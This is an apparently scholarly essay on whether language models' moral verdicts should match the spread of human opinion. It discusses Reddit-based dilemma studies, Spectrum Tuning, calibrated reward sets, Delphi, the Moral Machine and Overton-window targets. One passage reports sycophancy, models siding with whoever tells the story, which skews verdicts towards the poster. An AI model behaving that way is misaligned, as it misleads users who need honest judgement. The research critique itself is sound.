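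The coin-tosser has a gap of about 0.08 on the most contested dilemmas and 0.45 on the most settled, while the majority program has a gap of 0.45 on the most contested and 0.05 on the most settled. The models seem to show the same pattern as the majority program, but less strongly. They matched people well where more than 90 per cent agreed. Near an even split, the gap was about 0.34 for OpenAI's models and 0.3 for the mixture of all ten, and even the best models often gave one verdict nearly every time.

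*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* reports, as its main finding, that the gap between model and human judgements grows as people disagree more. But any model that puts too much weight on one verdict will show this pattern, even if it understands contested dilemmas as well as settled ones. The finding is therefore good evidence that models are overconfident, but it is only weak evidence of any other failing.

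Sampling noise explains little of the rise. At this sample size, noise alone would make a perfect model's gap only about 0.06 larger in the most contested band than in the most settled one. Noise adds even less when the true gap is large, because random errors in opposite directions mostly cancel out. If the true gap were 0.30 on every dilemma, noise would raise the measured average by less than 0.01.

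All ten models in the table date from 2024 or early 2025, so it is a poor guide to how current models would score. But in the study by Dillion and colleagues, repeated answers from the newer GPT-5 also matched people poorly. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 leading models with representative samples from five countries, 15,000 people in all, and found that people's preferences varied substantially more than the models' responses.

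### The forum and the filter

The forum has more than 22 million members, who write in English, probably reflect Western norms, and are comfortable discussing private conflicts in public. They can also read earlier replies before posting, so 32 comments may contain less independent information than 32 survey answers.

The researchers tried to account for who comments by telling models to answer as a Reddit user of a given age and gender, based on what users disclose about themselves. The gap was 0.29, larger than for OpenAI's models without this instruction. When the profiles were instead inferred from commenters' activity elsewhere on Reddit, the gap was 0.27. Demographics may explain little of the gap, or models may be bad at playing these roles.

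Models train on a great deal of Reddit text, so the researchers tried to avoid testing whether models remembered the posts. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite every post as a neutral account, then asked it three times whether the rewrite still resembled a forum post. They kept only the 7.2 per cent of posts that it never flagged. This precaution is sensible, but it selects the posts least typical of the forum, so the results may not hold for the other 93 per cent.

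The filter may even have reversed the balance of verdicts. The 2025 preprint of *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* reported that 63 per cent of the original comments found the poster not at fault and 27 per cent at fault. The published version gives the opposite figures for the filtered set. Either the filter turned a lenient sample into a harsh one, or one version has the labels the wrong way round. (Neither pair adds up to 100, although the researchers kept only two verdicts.)

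I would worry more about the rewriting, because people judged the original posts while the models judged the rewrites.

One hundred participants answered questions about a few dilemmas, with some reading the originals and others reading neutral rewrites. Among those who read the rewrites, 86 to 92 per cent gave the most common answer from those who read the originals. But the questions covered facts, such as who was involved and what they did, so readers might agree on the answers and still judge a rewrite more or less harshly than the original.

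The rewriting also largely removed an error that real users are likely to encounter. On the original posts, models matched commenters well when over 90 per cent supported the poster (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.12) but much less well when over 90 per cent blamed the poster (above 0.35). After rewriting, the figures were 0.12 and 0.14. The researchers attribute the original gap to sycophancy, the tendency of models to side with whoever is asking. People who ask for advice usually tell the story from their own side, so the published gaps probably understate the error for users whom most people would blame.

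### Which values the models cite

The researchers also compared the reasons behind the verdicts. They used a model called Value Kaleidoscope to extract 3,783 different value expressions from the reasons people and models gave. Clustering software, GPT-4o-mini and five human reviewers then reduced these to 60 values, such as autonomy, honesty and loyalty.

Models mostly cite values that people also cite, but they rarely cite the less common ones. The ten values that models cited most often made up 81.6 per cent of their mentions, while people's top ten made up 35.2 per cent of theirs. Nine values appear on both lists. Autonomy comes first on both, with 22.3 per cent of models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of people's.

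The difference is smaller within a single dilemma. On a measure of spread from 0 (one value only) to 1 (an even spread), people averaged 0.57 and models 0.46. Much of the larger difference in the pooled figures therefore seems to come from models citing the same few values across dilemmas. The human figures also combine comments from a very large number of people, and no individual commenter cites close to 60 values.

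### Prompting with sampled values

The researchers then tried to close the gap with Dynamic Moral Profiling, a method that changes the prompt and leaves the model alone. It has four steps:

1. Count how often each of the 60 values occurs in all the human reasons.
2. For each topic, fit a separate set of value frequencies, using a Dirichlet distribution centred on the overall ones. A Dirichlet distribution generates random sets of shares that add up to 1, and a setting called α controls how closely they follow the centre.
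3. For each dilemma, sample as many value profiles from its topic as there are human judgements. One profile might be autonomy 0.5, care 0.3 and honesty 0.2.
4. Give the model the dilemma once with each profile, tell it to judge by those weights, and count the verdicts.

The researchers set α to 10. Under the Dirichlet distribution alone, autonomy's share of 5.5 per cent then varies between topics with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. At an α of 50, the standard deviation would be about 3 points, and the topics would look much more alike.

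The average gap fell from 22 points for the mixture of models to 8 points. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* reports this as a 64.3 per cent improvement (the rounded figures give 63.6). The figure measures verdicts, although the paper's introduction describes it as better alignment with human values. The values that models cited also became more varied, with the top ten's share falling from 81.6 to 51.3 per cent, but this is less impressive because the prompt supplies the values.

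Random variety in the prompts can't explain the whole gain, because the researchers saw no improvement when they sampled profiles in the same way from the six broad concerns of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of moral judgement. But the gain depends heavily on α. The gap was 13.7 points with α at 5 and 11.6 with α at 20, so the headline figure comes from the setting that scored best.

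Averaged over the five bands, even a perfect model would also show a gap of about 8 points by chance. The method's gap of 5 points in the most contested band is hard to explain. Even if the model's probability on each dilemma exactly equalled the observed human share, 32 independent answers would miss that share by about 7 points on average. The answers may have been less random than independent draws, but the paper does not discuss this.

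A test on 300 more dilemmas gives a better estimate because the researchers had not used them to build the list of values. The gap fell from 24 points to 11, a reduction of 54.2 per cent. These dilemmas came from the same forum, so the test does not cover a new population.

The researchers also merged several profiles into a single reply meant to reflect the range of reasonable views. One hundred people each compared five such replies with ordinary ones and rated the merged replies 0.35 points more pluralistic on a seven-point scale. They preferred the merged reply in 258 of the 500 comparisons (51.6 per cent). The paper calls this preference statistically significant (p = 0.032), but a split this close to even could easily arise by chance.

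### Why post-training narrows the answers

We would expect this kind of overconfidence from the usual way of turning a base model into an assistant. Developers train a reward model, which scores replies, on people's choices between pairs of replies. The standard version, called Bradley–Terry, sets the scores r₁ and r₂ so that the share of people who prefer the first reply is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring replies, with a penalty for moving too far from the base model.

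Take a simplified care-home question with only two answers. A base model says "acceptable" 60 per cent of the time and "wrong" 40 per cent, exactly like the population, and 60 per cent of raters prefer the reply that says "acceptable". The difference in reward is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1:

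| β | Probability of "acceptable" after training |
|---|---|
| No reward training | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 |

The raters' views are the same in every row. Training counts their 60 per cent majority a second time, on top of the base model's own 60 per cent, and a weaker penalty magnifies it further. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) also attributes the loss of minority views to using a single reward for people who disagree.

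The usual ways of collecting preferences also can't capture the diversity of people's values, Zhang and colleagues found, because the candidate replies shown to raters are too alike. If both replies call the care-home move acceptable, a rater who thinks it's wrong can't show it.

The 2024 paper that proposed the three targets included an early test of whether post-training has this effect. It compared base models with post-trained versions on questions from GlobalOpinionQA and on a 120-item personality questionnaire. The figures are Jensen–Shannon distances from people's answers, before and after post-training:

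| Model | United States | Japan | Personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, Alpaca version | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.40 → 0.45 | 0.22 → 0.32 |
| LLaMA, Tulu version | 0.38 → 0.52 | 0.40 → 0.54 | 0.22 → 0.48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.47 → 0.57 | 0.37 → 0.51 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.40 → 0.55 | 0.42 → 0.46 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.33 → 0.51 | 0.29 → 0.56 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.42 → 0.43 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

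The distance rose in every case except GPT-3 on the personality questionnaire. That exception is hard to interpret because OpenAI had withdrawn the original models, and the researchers could not confirm that one of the two replacements was the base version of the other.

The base models did not match people well either. American and Japanese answers were only 0.26 apart, so the American survey would have predicted the Japanese one better than any model in the table did.

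### Spectrum Tuning

The models in that comparison are old, but Sorensen and colleagues found the same effect in newer ones while developing Spectrum Tuning. This post-training method trains models on many individual answers to the same task. They assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. Some tasks consist of one person's answers to a survey, and others of interchangeable texts or draws from a random process.

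Each training sequence starts with a description of the task, followed by answers in random order, each preceded by its question if it has one. The software applies the training penalty only to the answers. When the model predicts the first answer, it can use only the description and any question, so it does best by giving every valid answer its true probability. For later answers it can also use the earlier ones, so it learns to adjust to the person or process that produced them. The software omits the description from one in five sequences, so the model must infer the task from the answers alone.

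Sorensen and colleagues started from three base models and tested the results on seven datasets from sources absent from the training data. They read the probability of each valid answer and rescaled these to add up to 1. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) for two of the datasets, GlobalOpinionQA and a collection of opinions called Habermas, and the average for all seven:

| | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
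|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA: Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| GlobalOpinionQA: Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| GlobalOpinionQA: Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |
| Habermas: Gemma 3 12B | 0.147 | 0.436 | 0.149 |
| Habermas: Qwen3 14B | 0.127 | 0.434 | 0.123 |
| Habermas: Llama 3.1 8B | 0.155 | 0.242 | 0.151 |
| Average, all datasets and models | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |

The developers' own instruction-tuned versions were further from the target than the base models in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was Llama on an artificial task about drawing from an urn. Spectrum Tuning beat the base model in ten comparisons, tied in ten and lost in one. On average, the base models already had about nine-tenths of Spectrum Tuning's advantage over instruction tuning.

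Spectrum Tuning makes the base model's distribution much easier to use. Base models put only about half their probability on valid answers, while Spectrum-tuned models put over 90 per cent there, a difference the rescaling hides. The instruction-tuned models' scores come from token probabilities, which Meister and colleagues found understate how well such models can forecast opinion.

The narrowing seems to be reversible. When Sorensen and colleagues applied Spectrum Tuning to the instruction-tuned models, the average divergence was 0.069, the same as when they applied it to the base models. Either instruction tuning had not destroyed what the models needed to match these distributions, or about 39,000 training sequences were enough to restore it.

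Instruction tuning also weakened what Sorensen and colleagues call in-context steerability, a model's ability to change its predictions in response to new information in the prompt. For example, a model might see twenty of a person's survey answers and have to predict the next one. Instruction-tuned models were significantly less accurate than the base models in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only seven. Two of those seven involved predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what developers train these models for. On tests of general ability with examples in the prompt, accuracy fell in only two of 24 comparisons, so the models had not simply become worse at using examples.

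Accuracy understates how much instruction tuning changes a model's predictions. When Gemma predicted individual answers from the World Values Survey, an international survey that includes many moral questions, instruction tuning lowered its accuracy only from 42.1 to 40.4 per cent. But its average log loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10, which is equivalent to the probability it gave a person's actual answer falling from 22 per cent to less than 2 per cent. The loss rose because the tuned model left almost no probability for answers other than its best guess. Spectrum Tuning brought the loss down to 1.36.

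Sorensen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may leave models with strong priors that examples cannot override, or train them too heavily on tasks with one right answer, but they did not test either explanation. Models trained with their own method, Spectrum tuning, are generally worse than instruction-tuned ones on standard tests of ability. They raise the possibility that the aims of the two kinds of tuning conflict so deeply that developers will need separate models. None of the seven held-out datasets is purely moral. GlobalOpinionQA comes closest, but it mixes value questions with politics and other topics.

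### Several rewards instead of one

Halpern and colleagues keep the usual reward training but replace the single reward model with a weighted set of them. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of replies, the total weight of the reward models that rank one reply higher equals the share of people who prefer it. If 60 per cent of raters prefer "acceptable" to "wrong", then reward models with a combined weight of 0.6 must rank "acceptable" higher. A single reward model can only predict 0 or 100 per cent, so its squared error on this pair is at least 0.16. Developers would train one language model on each reward model and, for the distributional target, answer each request with a language model picked at random in proportion to the weights.

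The method needs only the share of raters who preferred each reply, not who they were. Halpern and colleagues argue that demographic groups explain only part of people's disagreement. Sorensen (2025) supports this in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, which reports that clusters based on the values behind people's judgements were far more predictive than the same number of demographic groups.

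Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set of rewards is computationally intractable in general, but that a small set can come close, because the number of rewards needed for an average squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε. They also prove that developers can drop rewards that disagree with people unusually often without losing much calibration. This would not remove ordinary minority views. On questions that split 60 to 40, a reward that always sides with the minority disagrees with 60 per cent of people, compared with 40 per cent for the best possible reward. It would be dropped only if it disagreed at least twice as often as the best one, which here means with at least 80 per cent of people.

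In their experiments, such sets had a lower calibration error than the best possible single reward. But a set can be pairwise calibrated and still miss the distributional target. Suppose half a population ranks the care-home answers "acceptable", "only as a last resort", "wrong", and the other half ranks them in reverse. Every pair splits evenly, and "only as a last resort" is nobody's first choice. In another population, half the people rank them "only as a last resort", "acceptable", "wrong", and the rest in reverse. Every pair still splits evenly, but "only as a last resort" is the first choice of half the people. A set of rewards calibrated to one population is therefore equally calibrated to the other, but the models trained on it would give the wrong answers for one of them. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many mixtures of preferences fit the same pairwise data.

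### Training on survey shares and moral verdicts

Researchers can also train a model directly on the share of survey respondents who chose each answer. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, did this with results from different countries, adjusting the model to bring its probabilities for the answer options closer to the survey shares. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models on American opinion polls from the Pew Research Center and tested them on new topics, new groups and a different survey, the General Social Survey. Those are the right tests for this target, because a developer who already has a population's answers to a question has little need for a model to predict them. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate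 Survey Response Distributions* (2025) distinguishes between improving an estimate for a question that already has a few answers and predicting the answers to a question that has none.

Some methods help on unfamiliar material. Pham, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Alignment for Large Language Models under Domain Shift*, report average relative reductions in JS of up to 44 per cent across tests inside and outside the training domain. Matching the shares still leaves other errors, and Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, note that simulated surveys also get the variance of answers wrong and understate the links between people's characteristics and their opinions.

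Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, leave the model unchanged and correct its output. They fit a regression that uses the probability a model gave an answer to predict the share of people who chose it, then rescale the predictions to add up to 1. On held-out questions from three surveys, this raised their alignment score by an average of 16.3 points, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. As few as one to ten distributions of human answers were enough to fit the correction, but it made the match worse for some groups.

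Their World Values Survey results come closest to testing moral judgement, but they seem to be weaker evidence of learning than the average. When the prompt named no group, nine of the 15 combinations of model and method in the main results scored exactly 80.3 after correction, although their scores before it ranged from 46.5 to 75.3. The regression may be discarding most of what each model predicted and returning nearly the same shares every time. The test also used only four questions, a tenth of the survey's 40.

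Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity*, fine-tuned three models with seven or eight billion parameters directly on moral verdicts and tested them on held-out items. The verdicts came from two Scruples datasets. One has 10,000 pairs of actions, for which paid annotators chose the less ethical action, and the other has 32,000 stories from r/AmITheAsshole.

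Fine-tuning improved two of the models by about 29 per cent on the pairs and the third by 5 per cent, measured by a loss that compares the model's probabilities with the annotators' votes. This still left all three close to a model that always gives both actions a probability of 0.5, which has a cross-entropy of 0.693. They scored 0.684, 0.699 and 0.700, so two of them were slightly worse than that baseline. They did better on the stories, at 0.601 to 0.665, but the researchers had reduced each set of story votes to the majority's verdict, which removes the disagreement that a distributional model has to learn.

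## Whether a model's moral answers should follow a population's

A gap between a model's moral answers and a population's is a fault only if the model ought to answer as the population does. The usual reasons for thinking so fit together into an argument with three premises:

1. Developers are not entitled to impose one answer to a contested moral question on everyone who uses their model.
2. The fair substitute is to represent each answer in proportion to the number of people who hold it.
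3. A model achieves this by sampling its answers in those proportions.

The argument has some force, because a developer who trains a model always to call the care-home move acceptable overrules four in ten people in country A, none of whom had a say. Sorensen and colleagues argue that AI systems should reflect the diversity of human values, which is close to the second premise, but they don't conclude that a model should give advice by sampling.

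### Popular judgements can be wrong

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a model that judges everyday situations. Given "killing a bear to save a child", for example, it answered "it's okay". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million judgements, mostly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States (*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, 2025). On new examples from the same collection, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 79.5 per cent for GPT-4. Delphi gives one verdict per question and doesn't aim at the distributional target, but the main objection to it applies to any model that takes its moral answers from a population.

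Jiang and colleagues call their approach bottom-up because the model learns from examples of people's judgements instead of principles that researchers choose. They argue that this reduces the need for researchers to use their own moral judgement, an idea close to the first premise. They concede that they could not avoid some value-laden choices.

In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue that a judgement is not correct just because it is popular. They describe a contest in which a crowd guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was very close. The ox had a single weight that anyone could check, and they think it is a category error to treat morality the same way. They point out that most people in some parts of Europe hold anti-Roma views, and that defending slavery was once respectable. A model that perfectly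 matched those populations would repeat those views.

The ox example is a good reply to anyone who thinks the most common verdict must be right. But someone can defend proportional answers purely as fair treatment of people who disagree, without claiming that counting opinions shows which one is true. The Roma example is much harder to answer. Suppose that 60 per cent of a population approve of landlords turning away Roma tenants. A model that matches this distribution tells about 60 per cent of the landlords who ask that they may do it, and its fairness to the survey's respondents doesn't help the tenants.

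Talat, Blix and colleagues changed the wording of this objection between versions of their paper. In the first version, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), they wrote that the average of moral judgements "is not inherently correct". In 2022 they wrote only that it "does not necessarily reflect an immutable value" and may well be contested. The earlier wording is the better objection, because someone who favours matching a population can accept that values change and retrain the model when they do.

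Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi predicts people's judgements and does not prescribe a moral truth. They now describe it more carefully. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) presented a model trained to "reason about descriptive ethical judgments", whereas the 2025 paper presents one that predicts the judgements of participants in the United States.

Talat and colleagues had already rejected the distinction between predicting and prescribing. In their view, a system that answers "it's wrong" has issued a moral verdict, whatever its developers intended. Delphi's public launch gives this view some support. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts out of Delphi, and the website added a disclaimer within days. A later disclaimer told people not to use the outputs as advice,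 which suggests that some people took "it's wrong" as more than a forecast of crowdworkers' answers.

Jiang and colleagues also don't judge moral answers only by how common they are. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every answer from Delphi that contradicted a statement as bias. Delphi's answers contradicted 1.3 per cent of the statements, or 0.2 per cent when the wording was changed to "should have the right", so most of the errors may come from Delphi treating the statements as claims about how the world is. But the standard came from the Declaration, not from a poll, so if most crowdworkers had denied that homeless people have some right, correctly predicting their answers would have counted as an error.

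They take this two-sided method from the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed looking for patterns in ordinary people's judgements and later argued that principles of justice must sometimes correct them. So both sides accept that popular judgements can be wrong and that counting opinions can't correct them, but they disagree about whether anyone should automate moral verdicts at all. Talat and colleagues argue that doing so cuts off the debate through which societies change their moral views, and that it obscures who is accountable, because the verdict appears to come from the public.

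Accountability is a problem for the first premise, because a developer who samples from a survey still chose the survey, the wording, the answer options and the year. Delphi's developers also chose what to count as a moral judgement. For example, Delphi's output labels drinking soy milk with a soy allergy as bad, which Talat and colleagues say is not a moral matter. Jiang and colleagues defend a broad collection by citing work in moral psychology that finds no coherent line between moral and conventional norms, but that work supports including manners, not allergies.

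The first premise seems right when several answers are reasonable, and developers then have good reason not to impose one. But the premise doesn't justify having a model repeat an answer just because many people give it.

### Whose proportions, and what protects minorities

Researchers have tried to settle some moral questions by surveying very large numbers of people. Self-driving cars may have to choose whom to endanger in a crash, but such crashes are too rare for a car to learn from, as *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) explains. The Moral Machine, an online game that Awad and colleagues described in 2018, collected people's opinions instead. Each session showed a player 13 dilemmas in which a car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used about 18 million of these choices, from 1.3 million people. The site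 later collected more than 30 million responses from more than 180 countries, according to *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019).

The players were people who found the website and wanted to play, so however many there were, they weren't a representative sample of any population. Even a perfect sample would leave open which population should count. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, cite a study in which Swiss residents had different preferences about self-driving cars from people elsewhere. A car that followed the pooled answers would therefore apply other countries' views on Swiss roads.

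Advice to individuals raises the same difficulty. If someone lives in country A and their parents live in country B, the chance that the model tells them the care-home move is wrong could be 10 or 60 per cent, depending on which country the developer picks. The developer would also have to decide whether frail parents' views should count for more because the decision is about them, and online surveys easily miss such people. Sorensen and colleagues ask which population a general model such as ChatGPT would target, and leave the question open.

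After choosing a population, developers still need a rule for combining its views. In 2018 Noothigattu and colleagues proposed one for the Moral Machine data. They estimated how much weight each player gave to features of the victims, averaged the weights over all players, and had the car follow the average. Feffer and colleagues show that this method doesn't give groups influence in proportion to their size, though it sounds as if it would.

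They consider a majority and a minority, each united in its views. A group's weights form an arrow in space, and the angle between the two arrows determines how often the groups disagree: never at 0 degrees, on half of all choices at 90, and always at 180. The average arrow lies between them but closer to the majority's, and the wider the angle, the less the minority gets. For a minority of 25 per cent, their model gives these results:

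| Choices on which the groups disagree | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| One-third | 23% |
| One-half | 20% |
| Two-thirds | 16% |
| Five-sixths | 9% |

This assumes that everyone is honest. If the groups exaggerate their views to pull the average their way, the majority can always choose a report that cancels out the minority's. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the two sides reach a pure-strategy equilibrium (a pair of reports that neither side would gain by changing), the majority wins every dispute. For a minority of 25 per cent, such an equilibrium exists unless the groups disagree on about nine choices in ten. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie, but then the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest.

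Randomised dictatorship, as economists call it, gives the minority its share by picking one person at random and following that person's view. A minority that makes up a quarter of the population then gets its way in a quarter of disputes on average, and nobody gains by lying about their view. The distributional target applies this rule afresh to each question, since sampling an answer in the population's proportions is the same as picking a respondent at random and repeating their answer. This gives the second premise some support, because the random draw is the only one of these rules that is proportional.

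Feffer and colleagues also report the standard complaints that the rule leaves "too much to chance" and ignores everyone except the person drawn. Another problem is that a proportional share of the answers represents a minority's views without protecting its members. When the question is whether landlords may turn away Roma tenants, each Roma respondent's objection counts once, the same as the opinion of someone the practice will never affect. Rights exist largely to stop majorities from settling such questions by numbers, and the distributional target has no such safeguard.

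### One draw per user

Proportions describe many answers, but a user who asks for advice normally gets one. If two people in country A describe the same care-home dilemma to a model that meets the target perfectly, they get different answers 54 per cent of the time. In 12 per cent of all cases, one person is told that the move is acceptable and the other that it is wrong. The same odds apply when one person asks twice in separate conversations.

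A user who wants permission can therefore keep asking. The chance of getting at least one "acceptable" is 84 per cent after two attempts and 94 per cent after three. The developer could store the first answer and repeat it to the same user, but chance would still have decided that answer. If the model draws its answer to each question separately, a user can also end up with a set of verdicts that no survey respondent would hold together.

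The third premise does not hold here. In a parliament elected by proportional representation, supporters of each view take part in the same debate. A model that samples gives each user only one view and doesn't mention the others. Lotteries can be a fair way to allocate something scarce, such as a place at a school, but moral views aren't scarce, and a model could tell every user about all three.

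There is still one decent argument for sampling. Sorensen and colleagues warn of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decisions depend on the same system. If millions of people consult a model that always gives the majority's verdict, it may push them all the same way, while a model that samples would preserve some variety across society. But although society in general benefits, a person who happens to get a rare view with no explanation is worse off. Telling everyone about the disagreement would preserve variety with much less harm to that person.

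### Reporting the distribution

One reply is that the model should report the distribution of the population's answers instead of sampling one. Each user in country A would learn that people there split 60, 30 and 10 per cent between the three answers. All users would get the same response, which removes the single-draw problem. Models are also usually better at stating percentages than at sampling in the right proportions.

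This reply also answers much of the criticism of Delphi, because "most people in this group would call it wrong" is a factual claim that a survey can check, rather than a verdict like "it's wrong". Talat and colleagues accept that a model might be useful for describing a population's ethical views, as long as researchers justify using it by comparing it with established methods such as surveys and behavioural experiments.

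If a model only reports a population's moral views, choosing the population is still a problem, but a more visible one, because the reply has to name the group and the user can ask about another. Popular but wrong views are also still a problem, though a smaller one. A landlord who learns that 60 per cent of people approve of turning away Roma tenants may well take the figure as permission. If the model adds that the practice is wrong, it is no longer only reporting, and its developer has taken a side.

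A model that reports percentages also misses the distributional target, since almost nobody in country A would answer the care-home question that way. And it doesn't answer the user's question, which was about what they may do rather than what other people think.

The reply fails altogether when a system has to act. An assistant with access to someone's email can either submit the care-home application or leave it alone, so its action can't match a 60–40 split in opinion. The assistant can sensibly leave that choice to the user, but when a self-driving car's brakes fail there is no time to ask, and the people at risk include pedestrians who never chose to use the car. Its developers must fix a rule in advance, perhaps to follow the most common answer, draw one at random or apply a principle about whom to protect. The survey shares don't determine which rule they should use.

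### Filtering out harmful answers first

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a model matching a population will often give harmful answers if many people in that population give them. They suggest having the model sample only from a window of reasonable answers, as in the Overton target.

Suppose a developer filters out "wrong" from the answers in country A. The other two shares rescale to 0.67 and 0.33, and the total variation distance from the population is 0.1, the same as the share removed. If the developer removes a view that 60 per cent of people hold, the distance is 0.6. The filter therefore moves the model furthest from the population when the majority is mistaken, which is the case that worried Talat and colleagues most.

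Jiang and colleagues tried two corrections of this kind on Delphi. First, they selected 78,131 questions that visitors had typed into its website, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and had annotators correct Delphi's answers. Retraining with these corrections cut its disagreements with the human-rights statements from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent. The judgements still came from crowdworkers, but the researchers decided which questions needed more of them. Second, they combined Delphi with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert. Accuracy rose by 3.7 per cent on morally charged trick questions and fell by 2.0 per cent on the crowdworkers' ordinary judgements. The loss is small, but we should expect some loss when rules override people's answers.

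Filtering is the most direct reply to the objection about harmful majorities, and any model that gives moral advice probably needs some form of it. But using it means accepting the objection to the first premise, because someone other than the population then decides which answers are acceptable. The developer also has to set a threshold for excluding answers. Filtering doesn't help the developer choose a population, and it only reduces the single-draw problem, because two users in country A still get different answers 44 per cent of the time after "wrong" is removed.

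### Keeping the target for research

The last reply is to drop the target for models that give advice and keep it for the research uses that Sorensen and colleagues mainly had in mind, such as testing survey questions before asking people. Randomness does no harm there, because no user is waiting for a verdict and a researcher can draw thousands of answers. The purpose of the study determines which population to match. Harmful views belong in the results, because a simulation of housing discrimination without hostile landlords would give false answers.

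Almost none of the moral objections apply here, because nobody is claiming that the model's answers are right or settle anything fairly. The remaining questions, which are mostly empirical, are whether the original survey sampled the population well and whether the model matches the population both overall and within each group.

One objection still holds, and it concerns how people use the results. Talat and colleagues describe moral rules derived from existing judgements as "populism without democracy", since they appeal to the majority without letting anyone take part. Simulated surveys could be used in the same way. If a council simulated its residents' views on care homes and then set its policy without asking them, it might predict their answers accurately, but the residents would have had no chance to argue or change their minds.

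## Which moral views count as reasonable

A model that meets the Overton target gives every user all the reasonable views, rather than one picked at random. But the developer first has to decide which views are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues took the name for their answer from politics, where the idea had a narrower purpose.

### From electable policies to reasonable answers

In the mid-1990s, Joseph Overton of the Mackinac Center, a think tank in Michigan, came up with what he called the window of political possibility. His colleague Joseph Lehman recalls in WNYC Studios' *How Fringe Ideas Become Policy* that they needed a way to explain to donors how a think tank with no vote could affect legislation. Overton's idea was that politicians mostly support policies that society already accepts as legitimate, because they could lose an election by supporting anything else. In education,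 for example, almost no American politician proposes abolishing all government involvement or making every child attend a federal school.

The Overton window describes what a politician can safely support, whether or not it is right. It differs between countries and changes over time. A ban on alcohol was inside the American window during Prohibition and is now far outside it. The Mackinac Center accepts that false beliefs can also move the window, and gives the example of the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which contributed to support for the war.

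Sorensen and colleagues extend the idea to any question and use it to decide what a model should include in its response. An answer is reasonable if it passes either an evidence test (suggestive but inconclusive evidence) or a popularity test (agreement from significant swaths of the population), and a developer can then remove answers with a safety limit. (Some researchers use "Overton window" for something else, the range of political views that a model will express or refuse to express, as Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, report.)

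The popularity test also differs from Overton's original idea because it measures what people agree with, not what they will accept. Sorensen and colleagues suggest either setting a minimum level of support or running a further poll on which answers people find reasonable. The poll is closer to Overton's idea and would usually give a wider window, since most people find their own view and some others reasonable.

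### Counting people and weighing reasons

An answer needs to pass only one test, so the evidence test can add unpopular answers to the window but can't remove popular ones, even when they are mistaken.

Philosophers of education have had a very similar argument about when a teacher should present a question as open. In 2008 Michael Hand defended an "epistemic criterion" that goes back to a 1981 article by Robert Dearden. Under this criterion, teachers should teach a claim as true if people know it to be true, and leave a question open only if the evidence leaves more than one serious answer. Hand argued that a teacher who stays neutral whenever people disagree implies that consensus, not evidence, justifies a belief. He still defends the criterion in *Revisited* (2025).

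Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, sides with two critics of that argument, Warnick and Smith. They point out that a teacher who sets a maths problem and withholds the answer doesn't lead pupils to think there isn't one. This reply works well for classrooms but is weaker for a model that gives advice, because the user is asking a question, not doing an exercise. Tillson keeps the criterion for claims where a mistake could do serious harm, such as the claim that smoking greatly raises the risk of cancer. He also notes that Darwin's theory may have divided experts at first, and argues that it was knowledge even then, which a count of expert opinions at the time would not have shown.

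The evidence test is much harder to apply to moral questions. Evidence for a moral answer consists largely of arguments, for example that the answer has better consequences or fits better with other judgements people are confident about. Someone has to decide whether an argument is strong enough to count as suggestive. A developer who thinks there can be no evidence for moral claims will never use the test, and will judge whether a moral view is reasonable only by its popularity.

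### Rawls's alternative

John Rawls defined reasonable disagreement without counting anyone. His account starts with reasonable people, who have two characteristics according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*. They are willing to propose fair terms of cooperation and to keep to them if others do. They also accept what Rawls called the burdens of judgment, and what these imply for the use of political power. The burdens are six reasons why people who think carefully still disagree:

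- The evidence is complex and conflicting.
- People give the same considerations different weights.
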